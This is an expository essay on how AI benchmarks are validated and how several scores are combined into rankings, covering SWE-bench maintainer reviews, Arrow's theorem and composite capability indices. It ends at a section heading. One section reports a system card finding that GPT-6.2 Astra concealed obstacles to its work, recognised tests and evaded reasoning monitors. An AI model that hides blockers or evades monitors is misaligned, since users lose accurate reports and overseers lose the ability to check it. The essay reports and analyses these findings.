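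WeatherBench compares weather forecasts. GraphCast, a machine learning system, beat a leading physics-based forecast on several WeatherBench measures. For these scores to justify switching to GraphCast, an electricity company would need them to have consequential validity, which Freiesleben and Zezulka use to mean that the scores reflect the practical results of acting on the forecasts. The standard measures penalise missed storms too lightly, and GraphCast's longer-range forecasts tend to be too smooth. GraphCast also doesn't estimate its own uncertainty, and energy planners rely on such estimates. The company can use the scores as one piece of evidence, and it can add a measure to WeatherBench that fits its own costs.

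The Fragile Families Challenge of 2017 shows that people can also read too much into low scores. Researchers had followed more than 4,200 American families for 15 years, and 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes at the end of that period, such as a teenager's school grades or whether a parent would lose a job. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for job loss. Some social scientists wondered whether life events are inherently unpredictable.

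That conclusion assumes that no better method or data would have helped. The data contained 12,942 variables, about three for every family, which makes real patterns hard to find. Researchers later interviewed 40 of the children and their families, and learned that one girl with surprisingly good grades had strong support from people outside her immediate family, which the survey hadn't asked about. Another study, of people in their forties, reached 0.53 for hourly wages. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude only that predictions of individual life events are likely to be poor overall, particularly for young people in marginalised groups.

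### Whether programmers would accept the repair

SWE-bench Verified allows an unusually direct check of criterion validity. A system that scores 60% has passed the hidden tests on 60% of the tasks, and a reader may conclude that it can resolve 60% of real software faults. In an open-source project, maintainers review each proposed repair and decide whether it is good enough to merge into the official code.

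METR, which studies what AI systems can do, first looked at this gap in a trial. Its *Research Update* (2025) describes 18 tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken human programmers 1.3 hours on average, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all the programmers' tests on 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the model's patches (proposed changes) and judged that none could be merged as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and the staff estimated that these needed another 26 minutes of work on average. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The sample was very small, though, and the reviewers didn't maintain the projects.

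A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 patches by five AI systems, covering 95 tasks. The maintainers didn't know which patches came from AI, although they may sometimes have guessed. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

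METR used that 68% as a baseline. If maintainers accepted a system's patches on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score was 34/68, or 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers' acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated score (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points before it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests. Some of the rejected patches had untidy code, but others broke something else or failed to fix the fault.

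Tests can raise the score by passing a patch that no maintainer wants, because they don't check whether the code is readable or well organised. The flawed tasks that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified lower the score, because their tests reject some repairs that work. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. In a side check of 31 such patches across 27 tasks, it found valid work on only one task.

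The choice of criterion may also affect which system looks better. METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, at which each system succeeds half the time. GPT-5 ranked second of the five by the test results, at 39 minutes, but tied for last by the maintainers' judgments, at two minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on both, but its estimate fell from 50 minutes to eight. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length.

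Maintainers' verdicts are also imperfect. Maintainers rejected almost a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had once accepted, perhaps because standards had changed or because reviewers differ in taste. Cronbach and Meehl warned that a criterion may be no more valid than the test it is used to check, and gave the example of a psychiatrist who rated a relaxed patient as rigid partly because the patient had straightened a desk blotter.

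The systems also had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise a patch after review. METR therefore doesn't claim the systems are unable to meet the maintainers' standards, and thinks better instructions would solve many of the problems. The newest system in the study dates from 2025, so the gap may have changed.

The gap makes another METR result less surprising. In an early-2025 experiment, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI, although the best systems could already complete 40–52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. METR (2026) believes AI probably helps developers more now than it did in early 2025, but considers its newer data unreliable, partly because many developers refused to join a study that required them to do some of the work without AI.

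### General ability

A system's score on a coding benchmark can at least be compared with maintainers' decisions, but it is much harder to say what a test of general ability should be compared with. Raji and colleagues take their paper's title from a children's book in which Grover from *Sesame Street* visits a museum said to hold everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms are an arbitrary jumble, and the last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. They think benchmarks presented as measures of general ability are like this museum. Their argument has a weaker and a stronger form, with different evidence for each.

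The weaker form of the argument is that the benchmarks researchers have treated as general are not general. The history of GLUE, a collection of English-language tasks from 2018, supports this well. GLUE was supposed to encourage general language understanding. Its makers asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and reduced them to about nine, partly by dropping tasks that had licensing problems or were already too easy for existing systems. GLUE did not systematically cover the skills that understanding requires, such as handling negation. Yet in 2021 Microsoft described beating the human score on its successor, SuperGLUE, as an important milestone toward general AI. Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for concrete and well-defined tasks. For broader questions they recommend other methods, such as analysing a system's errors or designing items to probe particular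 weaknesses.

The stronger form of the argument is that no dataset could measure general ability, however large or carefully built. Every dataset is finite and reflects somebody's point of view, while general ability is open-ended, and adding more tasks would not change that. The argument is about what a dataset can show, so it would hold even for a system that had general ability.

A dataset's finite size is not enough to prove the point, since pollsters can estimate the opinions of millions of voters from a thousand interviews. But pollsters know who the voters are and can select some at random, whereas nobody has a list of all the tasks that general ability includes. The makers of a general benchmark have to choose the tasks themselves, and people who disagree about what general ability is will disagree about the choice. So the stronger argument is still a valid objection to any benchmark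 that claims to be a representative sample of everything.

A test can also predict performance on tasks it doesn't contain, as the employer's block puzzle does. ImageNet has no medical scans or satellite pictures, but it might help predict which systems will do well on them. A narrow test can predict broad performance if the abilities involved tend to rise and fall together across systems. Statisticians can investigate whether they do by looking for a common factor in many test results. An evaluator could also choose a wide range of unrelated tasks in advance and check how well the score predicts performance on them. As Cronbach and Meehl argued, successful predictions about very different behaviours are stronger evidence than as many successful predictions about similar ones.

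If such predictions succeeded, a benchmark could be a useful guide to general ability without representing all of it. But they might later fail. Cronbach and Meehl distinguish coaching that improves both a pupil's schoolwork and her test score from coaching that improves only the score. Training a system on thousands of exam-style questions may have either effect. If it raises only the score, a prediction that worked for last year's systems will be too optimistic about the new system.

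## Why one number cannot settle which system is better

Suppose evaluators solved every problem described so far, so that each test measured what it was supposed to measure and each score was accurate. A buyer comparing two systems would still have several scores for each, perhaps for accuracy, speed, price and honesty. She might hope to combine them into one number and buy whichever system had the higher one. The argument that no such number can settle the comparison for everybody has three premises:

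1. Systems differ in several ways that matter to their users.
2. Often, neither of two systems is at least as good as the other in all of these ways.
3. Users disagree about how much each difference matters, so that some would be better off with one system and some with the other.

A single number can rank only one of the two systems first, so it will mislead some users. No single number can therefore settle which system is better for all users, though one may well settle it for a particular user.

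### Dominance

One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. In the lamp company's first test, System B passed more letters of each of the three kinds than System C did. B therefore dominates C on those criteria, and the manager can drop C without deciding how much overheating lamps matter. She can't choose between A and B this way, because A did better on deliveries and refunds but worse on lamps. System A passed more letters overall than C but doesn't dominate it, because A passed fewer of the letters about lamps.

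Dominance puts systems in a partial order, which can leave two systems with neither above the other, unlike a total order such as that of the whole numbers. Rodemann and Blocher (2024), in *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, call two methods incomparable if each is better than the other by some criterion. They compared three ways of training neural networks on eight problems, by the quality of the result and the time taken, and recorded a partial order for each problem instead of forcing the three into a ranking.

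Being incomparable is different from being tied. One more correct answer for either system would break a tie. But if System B had passed one more delivery letter, it would still be behind System A on deliveries and ahead on lamps, so neither would dominate.

One system dominates another if it does better on every criterion, and this becomes rarer as users consider more criteria. If a coin toss decided which of two systems did better on each criterion, one would dominate the other half the time with two criteria, but only about once in 500 times with ten. Dominance is more common than this in practice, because systems that do well on one test tend to do well on others. But including price often makes dominance less likely, because the more capable system is often more expensive.

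### How the weights decide

To choose between incomparable systems, a user has to decide how much of one thing she would give up for another. Evaluators usually express this as a weighted average. Suppose System A scores 90 on coding and 60 on translation, while System B scores 80 and 75. If coding has weight *w* and translation has the rest, the two averages are

A: 90*w* + 60(1 − *w*)

B: 80*w* + 75(1 − *w*).

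System A is ahead when 10*w* is more than 15(1 − *w*), that is, when coding has more than 60% of the weight. In general, if A leads by *a* points on one criterion and B leads by *b* points on the other, A is ahead when the first criterion's weight is more than *b* / (*a* + *b*).

With more criteria, the user multiplies each difference by its weight and adds up the results. A system that is ahead on even one criterion will come first if that criterion gets enough weight. So when A and B are incomparable, some weights favour A and others favour B. If A dominates B, no set of positive weights favours B.

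An evaluator who takes a plain average to avoid choosing weights is still choosing equal weights. Under that choice, System A gets 75 points and System B gets 77.5, so B ranks higher.

Buyers faced a choice of this kind in November 2026. *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, reports three systems' scores on an Artificial Analysis index and each system's cost per task.

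| System | Index score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | $26.54 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | $4.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | $1.01 |

None of the three systems beats another on both score and price. Moving from Sol to Astra costs about 60 cents per task for each extra point, and moving from Astra to Fable costs about $7.51. A user who would pay less than 60 cents for a point should choose Sol, one who would pay more than $7.51 should choose Fable, and anyone in between should choose Astra. This assumes that every point is worth the same to the user and that only the index and the price matter. A student with thousands of small questions and a drug company with one very hard problem could reasonably make different choices from the same table.

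A weighted average also can't express every reasonable preference. It lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another, and *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) questions whether it should. Suppose that on two tests, system A scores 90 and 60, system B scores 60 and 90, and system C scores 70 and 70. With equal weights, the averages are 75, 75 and 70. With any other weights, either A or B averages more than 75, so C never comes first. But C is the only system that meets the requirements of a user who needs at least 65 on both tests.

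### How the averaging rule decides

People who agree that two tests matter equally can still reach opposite conclusions if they average the scores differently. In an example from Smith's *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* (1988), two computers each run two programs that each perform 100 million arithmetic operations.

| | Computer A | Computer B |
|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 1 second | 10 seconds |
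| Program 2 | 1,000 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Total time | 1,001 seconds | 110 seconds |
| Average of times relative to the other computer | 5.05 | 5.05 |
| Geometric mean of times | 31.6 seconds | 31.6 seconds |
| Average speed, in millions of operations per second | 50.05 | 5.5 |

Computer B is about nine times as fast as Computer A by total time, but A is about nine times as fast as B by average speed. If the evaluator averages relative times instead, the result depends on which computer is the baseline. With B as the baseline, A takes a tenth of B's time on Program 1 and ten times B's time on Program 2. These ratios average 5.05, so A appears about five times slower than B. With A as the baseline, the ratios are ten and a tenth, so B appears about five times slower than A.

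Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, proposed using the geometric mean to avoid this. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. It gives the same comparison whichever computer is the baseline, and here it gives a tie.

Smith conceded that the geometric mean is consistent, but called it "consistently wrong", because it isn't proportional to the time a user has to wait. He recalculated one of Fleming and Wallace's examples, in which one program has 60% of the weight and another has 40%. Processor X takes 20 and 40 units of time on the two programs, Y takes 10 and 80, and Z takes 40 and 20. Y has the longest average time, at 38 units compared with 28 for X and 32 for Z, but the lowest geometric mean.

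Halving any one program's time lowers the geometric mean by the same amount, however long the program takes. Cutting Computer A's time on Program 1 from one second to half a second would lower the mean exactly as much as cutting its time on Program 2 from 1,000 seconds to 500. Someone who runs both programs would save half a second from the first change and more than eight minutes from the second.

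Smith is right about users who know their workload. But total time also rests on the assumption that the user runs each program equally often. If she runs Program 1 more than 100 times for every run of Program 2, Computer A finishes first. A buyer who doesn't know what she will run can't calculate her total time. For her, the geometric mean is at least a compromise that doesn't depend on the baseline.

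### Letting the tests vote

An evaluator might try to avoid weights and averages by using only each test's ranking of the systems. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare such a benchmark to an election in which the systems are candidates and the tests are voters. An obvious rule is majority voting on each pair of systems, which ranks one above the other if it does better on more of the tests.

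This rule can fail to produce a ranking. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HELM MMLU, which records several metrics for 23 language systems on the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam. These are three systems' results on formal logic, with faster and shorter answers counted as better.

| Place | Accuracy | Time | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.32 seconds) | GPT-3.5 (1.00 bytes) |
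| 2 | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.41 seconds) | GPT-4 (1.17 bytes) |
| 3 | GPT-3.5 (0.40) | GPT-4 (0.49 seconds) | Qwen1.5 (2.00 bytes) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each system loses to another on two of the three metrics, so choosing by majority produces no winner. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in elections in 1785. Gordienko and colleagues searched for three systems and three metrics that produced a cycle, and found them in 51 of the 57 subjects.

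In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no other voting rule fully avoids this kind of problem. With at least three candidates and at least two voters, no rule for combining rankings satisfies all of the following conditions.

| Condition | What it requires of a benchmark |
|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every possible combination of rankings by the tests |
| Social ordering | The result is a complete ranking with no cycles |
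| Weak Pareto | A system that beats another on every test ranks above it overall |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of two systems depends only on how each test orders those two |
| Non-dictatorship | No single test decides the order of every pair, whatever the other tests show |

Majority voting breaks the condition of social ordering. Many benchmarks use rules that always produce a ranking but break the condition of independence. The Borda count, for example, gives a system one point for each system it beats on each test. Suppose systems A and B enter a benchmark with five tests, and A does better on three of them, so A wins by three points to two. System C then enters. Three tests rank the systems A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. B now beats A by seven points to six, even though every test still ranks A and B in the same order as before.

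| System | Points from the three tests | Points from the two tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 |

System B now wins, although A and B are still in the same order on every test. System C loses to B on every test, so no one would choose it over B. But C ranks between B and A on two tests, which raises B's lead over A on each from one point to two.

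One argument for the Borda count is that if C comes between B and A on a test, that may be a sign that B's lead over A is large, and a large lead arguably should count for more. But the lead as the Borda count measures it depends on which other systems happened to enter. If twenty mediocre systems scored between B and A, B would appear far ahead even if its actual lead was two percentage points.

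Many real leaderboards have this weakness because they rank systems by mean win rate, the average share of other systems that a system beats, which gives the same ranking as the Borda count. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 systems on high school world history by accuracy, time and length, then added a version of Llama-2 that was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus. Adding it moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, below GPT-3.5, which had been fifth. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

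### What an average of scores assumes instead

Arrow's theorem applies only to rules based on rankings alone. An average also uses the size of the gaps between scores, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Adding System C to a benchmark doesn't change the averages of A and B, so their order stays the same. Rofin and colleagues checked this on two language benchmarks, GLUE and SuperGLUE. They started with two randomly chosen systems, added the others one at a time, and counted how often an addition changed the order of the systems already ranked. This happened about eight times per run on GLUE and five times on SuperGLUE under the Borda count, and never under the plain average.

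A plain average assumes that a point on one test is worth as much as a point on any other, which rankings don't require. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds for scores if nobody can say how a gain on one test compares with a gain on another.

The assumption can fail even if every test is scored from 0 to 100. System A scored 90 on coding and 60 on translation, and System B scored 80 and 75. If someone replaced a random half of the translation test's reference answers with nonsense that no system could match, A's translation score would fall to 30 and B's to 37.5. The translation test would still rank B above A, but the averages would be 60 for A and 58.75 for B, so A would overtake B. Halving the gap on the translation test has the same effect as halving its weight. Test makers affect these gaps whenever they choose how hard to make the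 items, usually without thinking of it as a choice of weights.

Averaging and voting can produce very different rankings. On GLUE, human test-takers rose by up to 13 places when Rofin and colleagues replaced the average with other rules. Two of the rules ranked humans second because humans had done best on several of the tests. All the rules put the same system first on GLUE, but on SuperGLUE three of the seven alternatives to the average put a different system first.

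### How unstable real benchmarks are

Zhang and Hardt measured both kinds of instability in seven "cardinal" benchmarks, which average scores, and eleven "ordinal" ones, which average win rates. They first calculated each benchmark's diversity, which is 0 if all its tests rank the systems alike and 1 if the rankings vary as much as random ones. They then looked for the change that would most disturb the overall ranking without changing how any test ranked the systems already in it. For the cardinal benchmarks, they replaced some correct answers in each test with random ones. For the ordinal benchmarks, they started with the top fifth of the systems and added some of the others.

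The more diverse a benchmark was, the more they could disturb it. These are their results for three of the cardinal benchmarks. The OpenLLM leaderboard has six rather different tests, including tests of mathematics and common sense.

| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of systems that changed order | Largest move, as a share of the greatest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
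| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

Across the cardinal benchmarks, diversity correlated at 0.96 with the share of pairs that changed order. The correlation was 0.61 across the ordinal benchmarks, where missing scores made diversity harder to estimate. In more than half of the ordinal benchmarks, one or more top systems moved at least half the greatest possible distance.

If all tests rank two systems in the same order, no choice of weights can reverse it. Similar tests tend to rank systems the same way, so a benchmark made of them gives a stable overall ranking but adds little to a single test. A benchmark with very different tests covers more of what users care about, but its overall ranking depends more on the weights.

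These figures are close to the worst case, because Zhang and Hardt searched for the most disruptive change and allowed themselves to randomise about 99% of the answers in a test, which nearly removes it. When they kept at least 10% of the answers in every test, the largest move was still between 18% and 71% of the greatest possible. Randomising answers is also arguably a relevant change, since it makes a test less informative. Still, the experiment shows how much a diverse benchmark's ranking depends on how widely each test spreads the systems' scores.

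### When the voting problem disappears

Arrow's theorem is about rules that have to work for every possible combination of rankings, and real tests don't produce every combination. Gordienko and colleagues examined three patterns that prevent cycles:

- The rankings are single-peaked if the systems can stand in a line, for example from smallest to largest, so that each metric has one best point on the line and systems rank lower the further they are from it on either side.
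- They are group-separable if any three or more systems divide into two groups, and every metric ranks one whole group above the other. The metrics may disagree about which group is better.
- They are distance-restricted, in the strictest form, if any two metrics disagree about the order of at most one pair of systems.

If any of these patterns holds, majority voting gives a complete ranking and satisfies Arrow's other conditions, though the first two patterns also require an odd number of metrics. On the subject of human aging, for example, three systems each came first on one metric. A newer version of GPT-4 was the most accurate, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and an older version of GPT-4 gave the shortest answers and came second on the other two metrics. The rankings are single-peaked with the older GPT-4 in the middle of the line, and it beats each of the others on two of the three metrics.

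In 46.5% of the 3,486 combinations of systems and metrics tested from HELM MMLU, at least one of the three patterns held on all 57 subjects. Any one of the patterns is enough to prevent cycles in majority voting, but voting can also avoid cycles without them. It therefore avoided cycles more often than the patterns held, in about 94% of cases when each subject was considered separately. The results depended heavily on the choice of metrics.

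| Metrics used | Single-peaked | Group-separable | No majority cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100% |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

HELM's accuracy metrics all check whether an answer matches the correct one, and differ only in how much extra text or odd formatting they tolerate, so we should expect them to agree. This may also explain the 99.94%. Two accuracy metrics that nearly always agree will nearly always form a majority over one efficiency metric, so the ranking is consistent largely because speed hardly affects it.

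The patterns were much rarer on OpenML, a public collection of machine learning datasets and results, where only 4 of 80 datasets showed any of them. Majority voting gave a complete ranking on 40 of the 80. On another 21, one system beat all the others, although some of the others formed cycles. For the remaining 19, Gordienko and colleagues recommend a shortlist, the smallest group in which every system beats every system outside it. The shortlist was shorter than the full list on 18 of them.

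An evaluator can therefore often get a coherent ranking from votes, but that ranking can still be wrong for a particular user. The older GPT-4 wins the vote on human aging when every metric counts equally, but someone who cares only about accuracy should choose the newer one. The argument from the three premises does not depend on Arrow's theorem, which rules out only one way of avoiding the choice of weights.

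### When one number is enough

Each of the three premises can be false in a particular case. Systems may differ in many ways, but a user with one purpose can convert all the differences into money or time if she knows what each one costs her. Suppose correcting a failed reply costs the lamp company $5 if the letter is about a delivery, $20 if it is about a refund, and $100 if it is about a damaged or overheating lamp. On the 200 March letters, System A's failures would have cost $1,430, System B's $760 and System C's $1,280. B is clearly the best choice, and C is cheaper than A even though it had the lowest pass rate.

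The manager doesn't need the $100 figure to be exact. B costs less than A as long as a failed lamp letter costs more than $16.25, and a single lawsuit over a fire would probably push the cost above that. Smith similarly claimed that a single number can predict a computer's performance very accurately if the buyer knows which programs she will run and how often.

These totals apply only to the lamp company. A company that sells only lampshades might get the same letters about deliveries and refunds but none about overheating. If each failure cost it as much as it costs the lamp company, A's failures would total $230 and B's $360, so it should choose A. If the lamp company published its totals of $760 and $1,430 as general measures of quality, those totals would mislead the lampshade company.

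The case for a single number is even stronger when one system dominates another, because the user doesn't need to know how much each measure matters. If one system is more accurate, faster, cheaper and more honest than another, every weighted average with positive weights will rank it first. In practice the scores contain some error, so a system that is really better on all of ten tests may score slightly lower on one of them by chance. A second run might reverse that difference, so it would be a mistake to treat the two systems as incomparable because of it.

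Users can also weight the tasks differently and still prefer the same system. System A, with its 90 on coding and 60 on translation, beats System B only for users who give coding more than 60% of the weight. If every user of a travel website would give coding between 10% and 40%, they should all choose B, and an average that uses any weight in that range will rank the two systems correctly for them. An evaluator who publishes an average can check this by calculating the weights at which the order changes and asking whether any likely user's weights would reverse the published ranking.

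### Word Lens and Google Translate

The two translation products that Warden describes fit all three premises. Google Translate had higher scores on still pictures and Word Lens was faster, so neither was better on both. Most users preferred Word Lens, but a weighted average of accuracy and speed would not fully explain their preference.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Google Translate translated 80% of photographs well and Word Lens only 50% of its video frames. If a user moved her phone to get three different views of a menu, and the errors in each were independent, Word Lens would give her at least one good translation 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³ = 0.875), in about a second. Speed was valuable partly because it let users make up for low accuracy, and an average that adds a fixed amount for each criterion can't represent that. A user translating a photograph sent by a friend couldn't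 move the camera, so she might have done better with Google Translate.

A senior colleague at Google told Warden that app store ratings were the only metrics that mattered and that everything else was an approximation. Ratings have an advantage over test scores because each user has already weighed speed against accuracy for herself, but an average rating combines the judgements of people who use the app for different things. If nine in ten of the people who rate an app use it to read menus and one in ten uses it to translate photographs from friends, the average will mostly reflect how well the app works for menus.

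### GPT-6.2 Astra's alignment results

OpenAI's November 2026 results raise the same difficulty for alignment, roughly how reliably a system does what its developers and users intend. OpenAI compared its new GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and the two did about equally well on most alignment tests. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new system took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a separate page on this behaviour, which it calls "blocker deception".

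Neither system is better on all of these results. A bank that lets a system move money between accounts may care most about improper actions. An editor who reads only the system's summary of its research may care more about omissions, because she can't replace a missing file if nobody tells her it is missing. If OpenAI had published a single alignment score, it might have been nearly the same for both systems, and neither the bank nor the editor would have learned what they needed to know.

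The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects alignment tests to become more misleading over time and the challenge to grow, so he reads similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. These results alone don't support so strong a conclusion, but he is right that awareness of testing makes the other scores harder to interpret. If the new system took fewer improper actions partly because it recognised more of the tests, the improvement may not carry over to real work. Adding a score for this awareness to a weighted average would not solve the problem, because the awareness affects how far anyone can trust the other scores.

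OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities separately for each category. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and the lower "High" threshold for biology and chemistry and for AI self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Sol received the same ratings except for self-improvement, where it did not reach "High". Separate ratings show which dangers each system poses, while an average could hide a "Critical" rating in one category behind low ratings in the others.

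## Composite indices and the case for one scale

Systems that do well on one test usually do well on the rest. This weakens the argument against a single number, which relies on systems leading on some tests and trailing on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks from different ones. If one underlying quantity drives most of these results, a single number can sum up a system with little loss.

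Psychologists express this idea with a latent factor model, which explains many observed scores by a few quantities that nobody observes directly. With one factor, a system's score on test *i* is

*x*ᵢ = λᵢ*f* + *e*ᵢ.

Here *f* is the system's general ability, and λᵢ, the test's loading, measures how strongly the score depends on it. The error *e*ᵢ covers everything else, such as luck or an odd answer format. If the scores are standardised and the errors are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. If every pair correlated at 0.73, each loading would be about 0.85, which is also each test's correlation with general ability. An average of ten such tests would correlate with it at 0.98, higher than any single test, because their errors largely cancel. For the same reason, a faulty answer key in one test would change the average little.

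These correlations depend on which systems are in the sample. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years will correlate more strongly, because systems released years apart differ on almost any task. Suppose general ability contributes 3 units of variance to scores across several years of systems, and each test's own errors contribute 1. Two tests then correlate at 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. Among this year's systems, ability might contribute only 0.5 units. If the errors stay the same, the correlation falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or 0.33. An index can be very good at distinguishing this year's systems from those of 2023 but not much help in choosing between two of this month's releases.

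### Same index, different profiles

A plain average is fair only if every system takes the same tests, and few do. Exam boards have a similar problem with pupils who sat different papers, and many of them solve it with item response theory. The Rasch model is its simplest version. A fuller one gives the chance of a correct answer as

*p* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−α(θ − *b*))),

where θ is again the ability and *b* the difficulty. The slope α says how sharply the chance rises with ability, and *c* is the chance of guessing correctly, such as 0.25 with four options. If enough systems have taken both of two tests, a statistician can work out how much harder one is than the other, and then place systems that took only one of them on the same scale.

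Suppose two systems each attempt 100 coding items and 100 image items. Every item has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and neither system can get an item right by guessing.

| | Coding | Images | Fitted ability θ | Predicted score on each test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 88% | 50% | 0.80 | 69% |
| System B | 50% | 88% | 0.80 | 69% |

Both systems passed 138 of 200 items, so they have the same ability θ on this scale. The predicted pass rate of 69% is off by 19 percentage points for each system on each test, and a buyer who needs a system to read images can't tell from θ which one to choose.

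Real systems can have similar composite scores but different strengths. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between systems. This sum captured about half the variation, and all its weights were positive, as one would expect of general ability. The next such sum gave positive weights to tasks in which a system operates a computer, and negative weights to video, vision and the hardest mathematics. The five systems that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 was in the top group and GPT-4o from November 2024 was in the bottom group, yet Epoch's index now puts them at 130.0 and 129.4. This second pattern was only just distinguishable from noise, so there may not be much more than this that the index leaves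 out.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch's index, the ECI, uses the item response formula but treats each benchmark as one long item. Epoch AI's *Overview* counted 41 benchmarks in June 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the calculation has four steps:

1. Epoch collects benchmark scores and keeps a system only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.
2. It fits a capability *C* for each system, and a difficulty *D* and slope α for each benchmark, so that the expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))). It fits all of these together, along with an estimate of how noisy each benchmark is.
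3. It stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.
4. It publishes an average estimate for each system and a 90% interval around it.

One point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The effect of one point on a score depends on the benchmark. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A system that rises from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

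In Epoch AI's table from about August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest value, 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were all within a point and a half of it, so the index gives little reason to prefer one of the four over the others. Some intervals were much wider. Qwen3-Max had a value of 143.8, with an interval from 140.5 to 157.8.

The index discards each system's pattern of strengths, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised system may get a low value despite being very capable in its own field. It also warns that developers can train for particular benchmarks and report only their best results. Epoch runs some tests itself and uses independent leaderboards, which reduces selective reporting but not training for the test. A system's value can also change when Epoch adds results for other systems, because it fits all the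 results together.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis chooses the weights in its index instead of fitting them. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories.

| Category | Tests and weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% |
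| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

The firm runs the tests under standard settings, puts every result on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies it by its weight and adds up the nine products. Most results are already on that scale because they are shares of tasks or criteria that a system satisfied. AA-Briefcase, a set of long office projects, instead produces an Elo rating, as used in chess. AI judges compare two systems' work on the same project, and the rating also reflects how many fixed criteria each system met. To convert the rating, the firm subtracts 500, divides by 2,000, and sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1.

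That conversion determines how much an Elo point adds to the index. A lead of 100 Elo points, which means winning about 64% of comparisons, adds 0.75 index points, about the same as solving five more of the 66 Terminal-Bench tasks. If the firm had divided by 1,000, the same lead would have added about as much as solving ten more. One index point is a hundredth of the highest possible weighted total, and it doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of any kind of work.

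The index leaves out speed and price, and the firm tests speech, visual reasoning and most other languages separately. The index also hides differences between the four categories. Raschka lists a score of 26.0 for Mistral Large 4, made up of 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general questions. A system that scored 26 in every category would have the same index but twice the science score.

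Artificial Analysis says its general index may not suit every use, but is confident that no other existing metric sums up language systems more usefully. It also publishes separate indexes for professions such as law and finance, which weight each ability by how often the work calls for it, according to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*. The finance and accounting index, for example, gives 30% to office tasks and 25% to business knowledge. An accountant has good reason to prefer it to the general index, because its weights are based on more than Artificial Analysis' own judgement.

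### METR's time horizon

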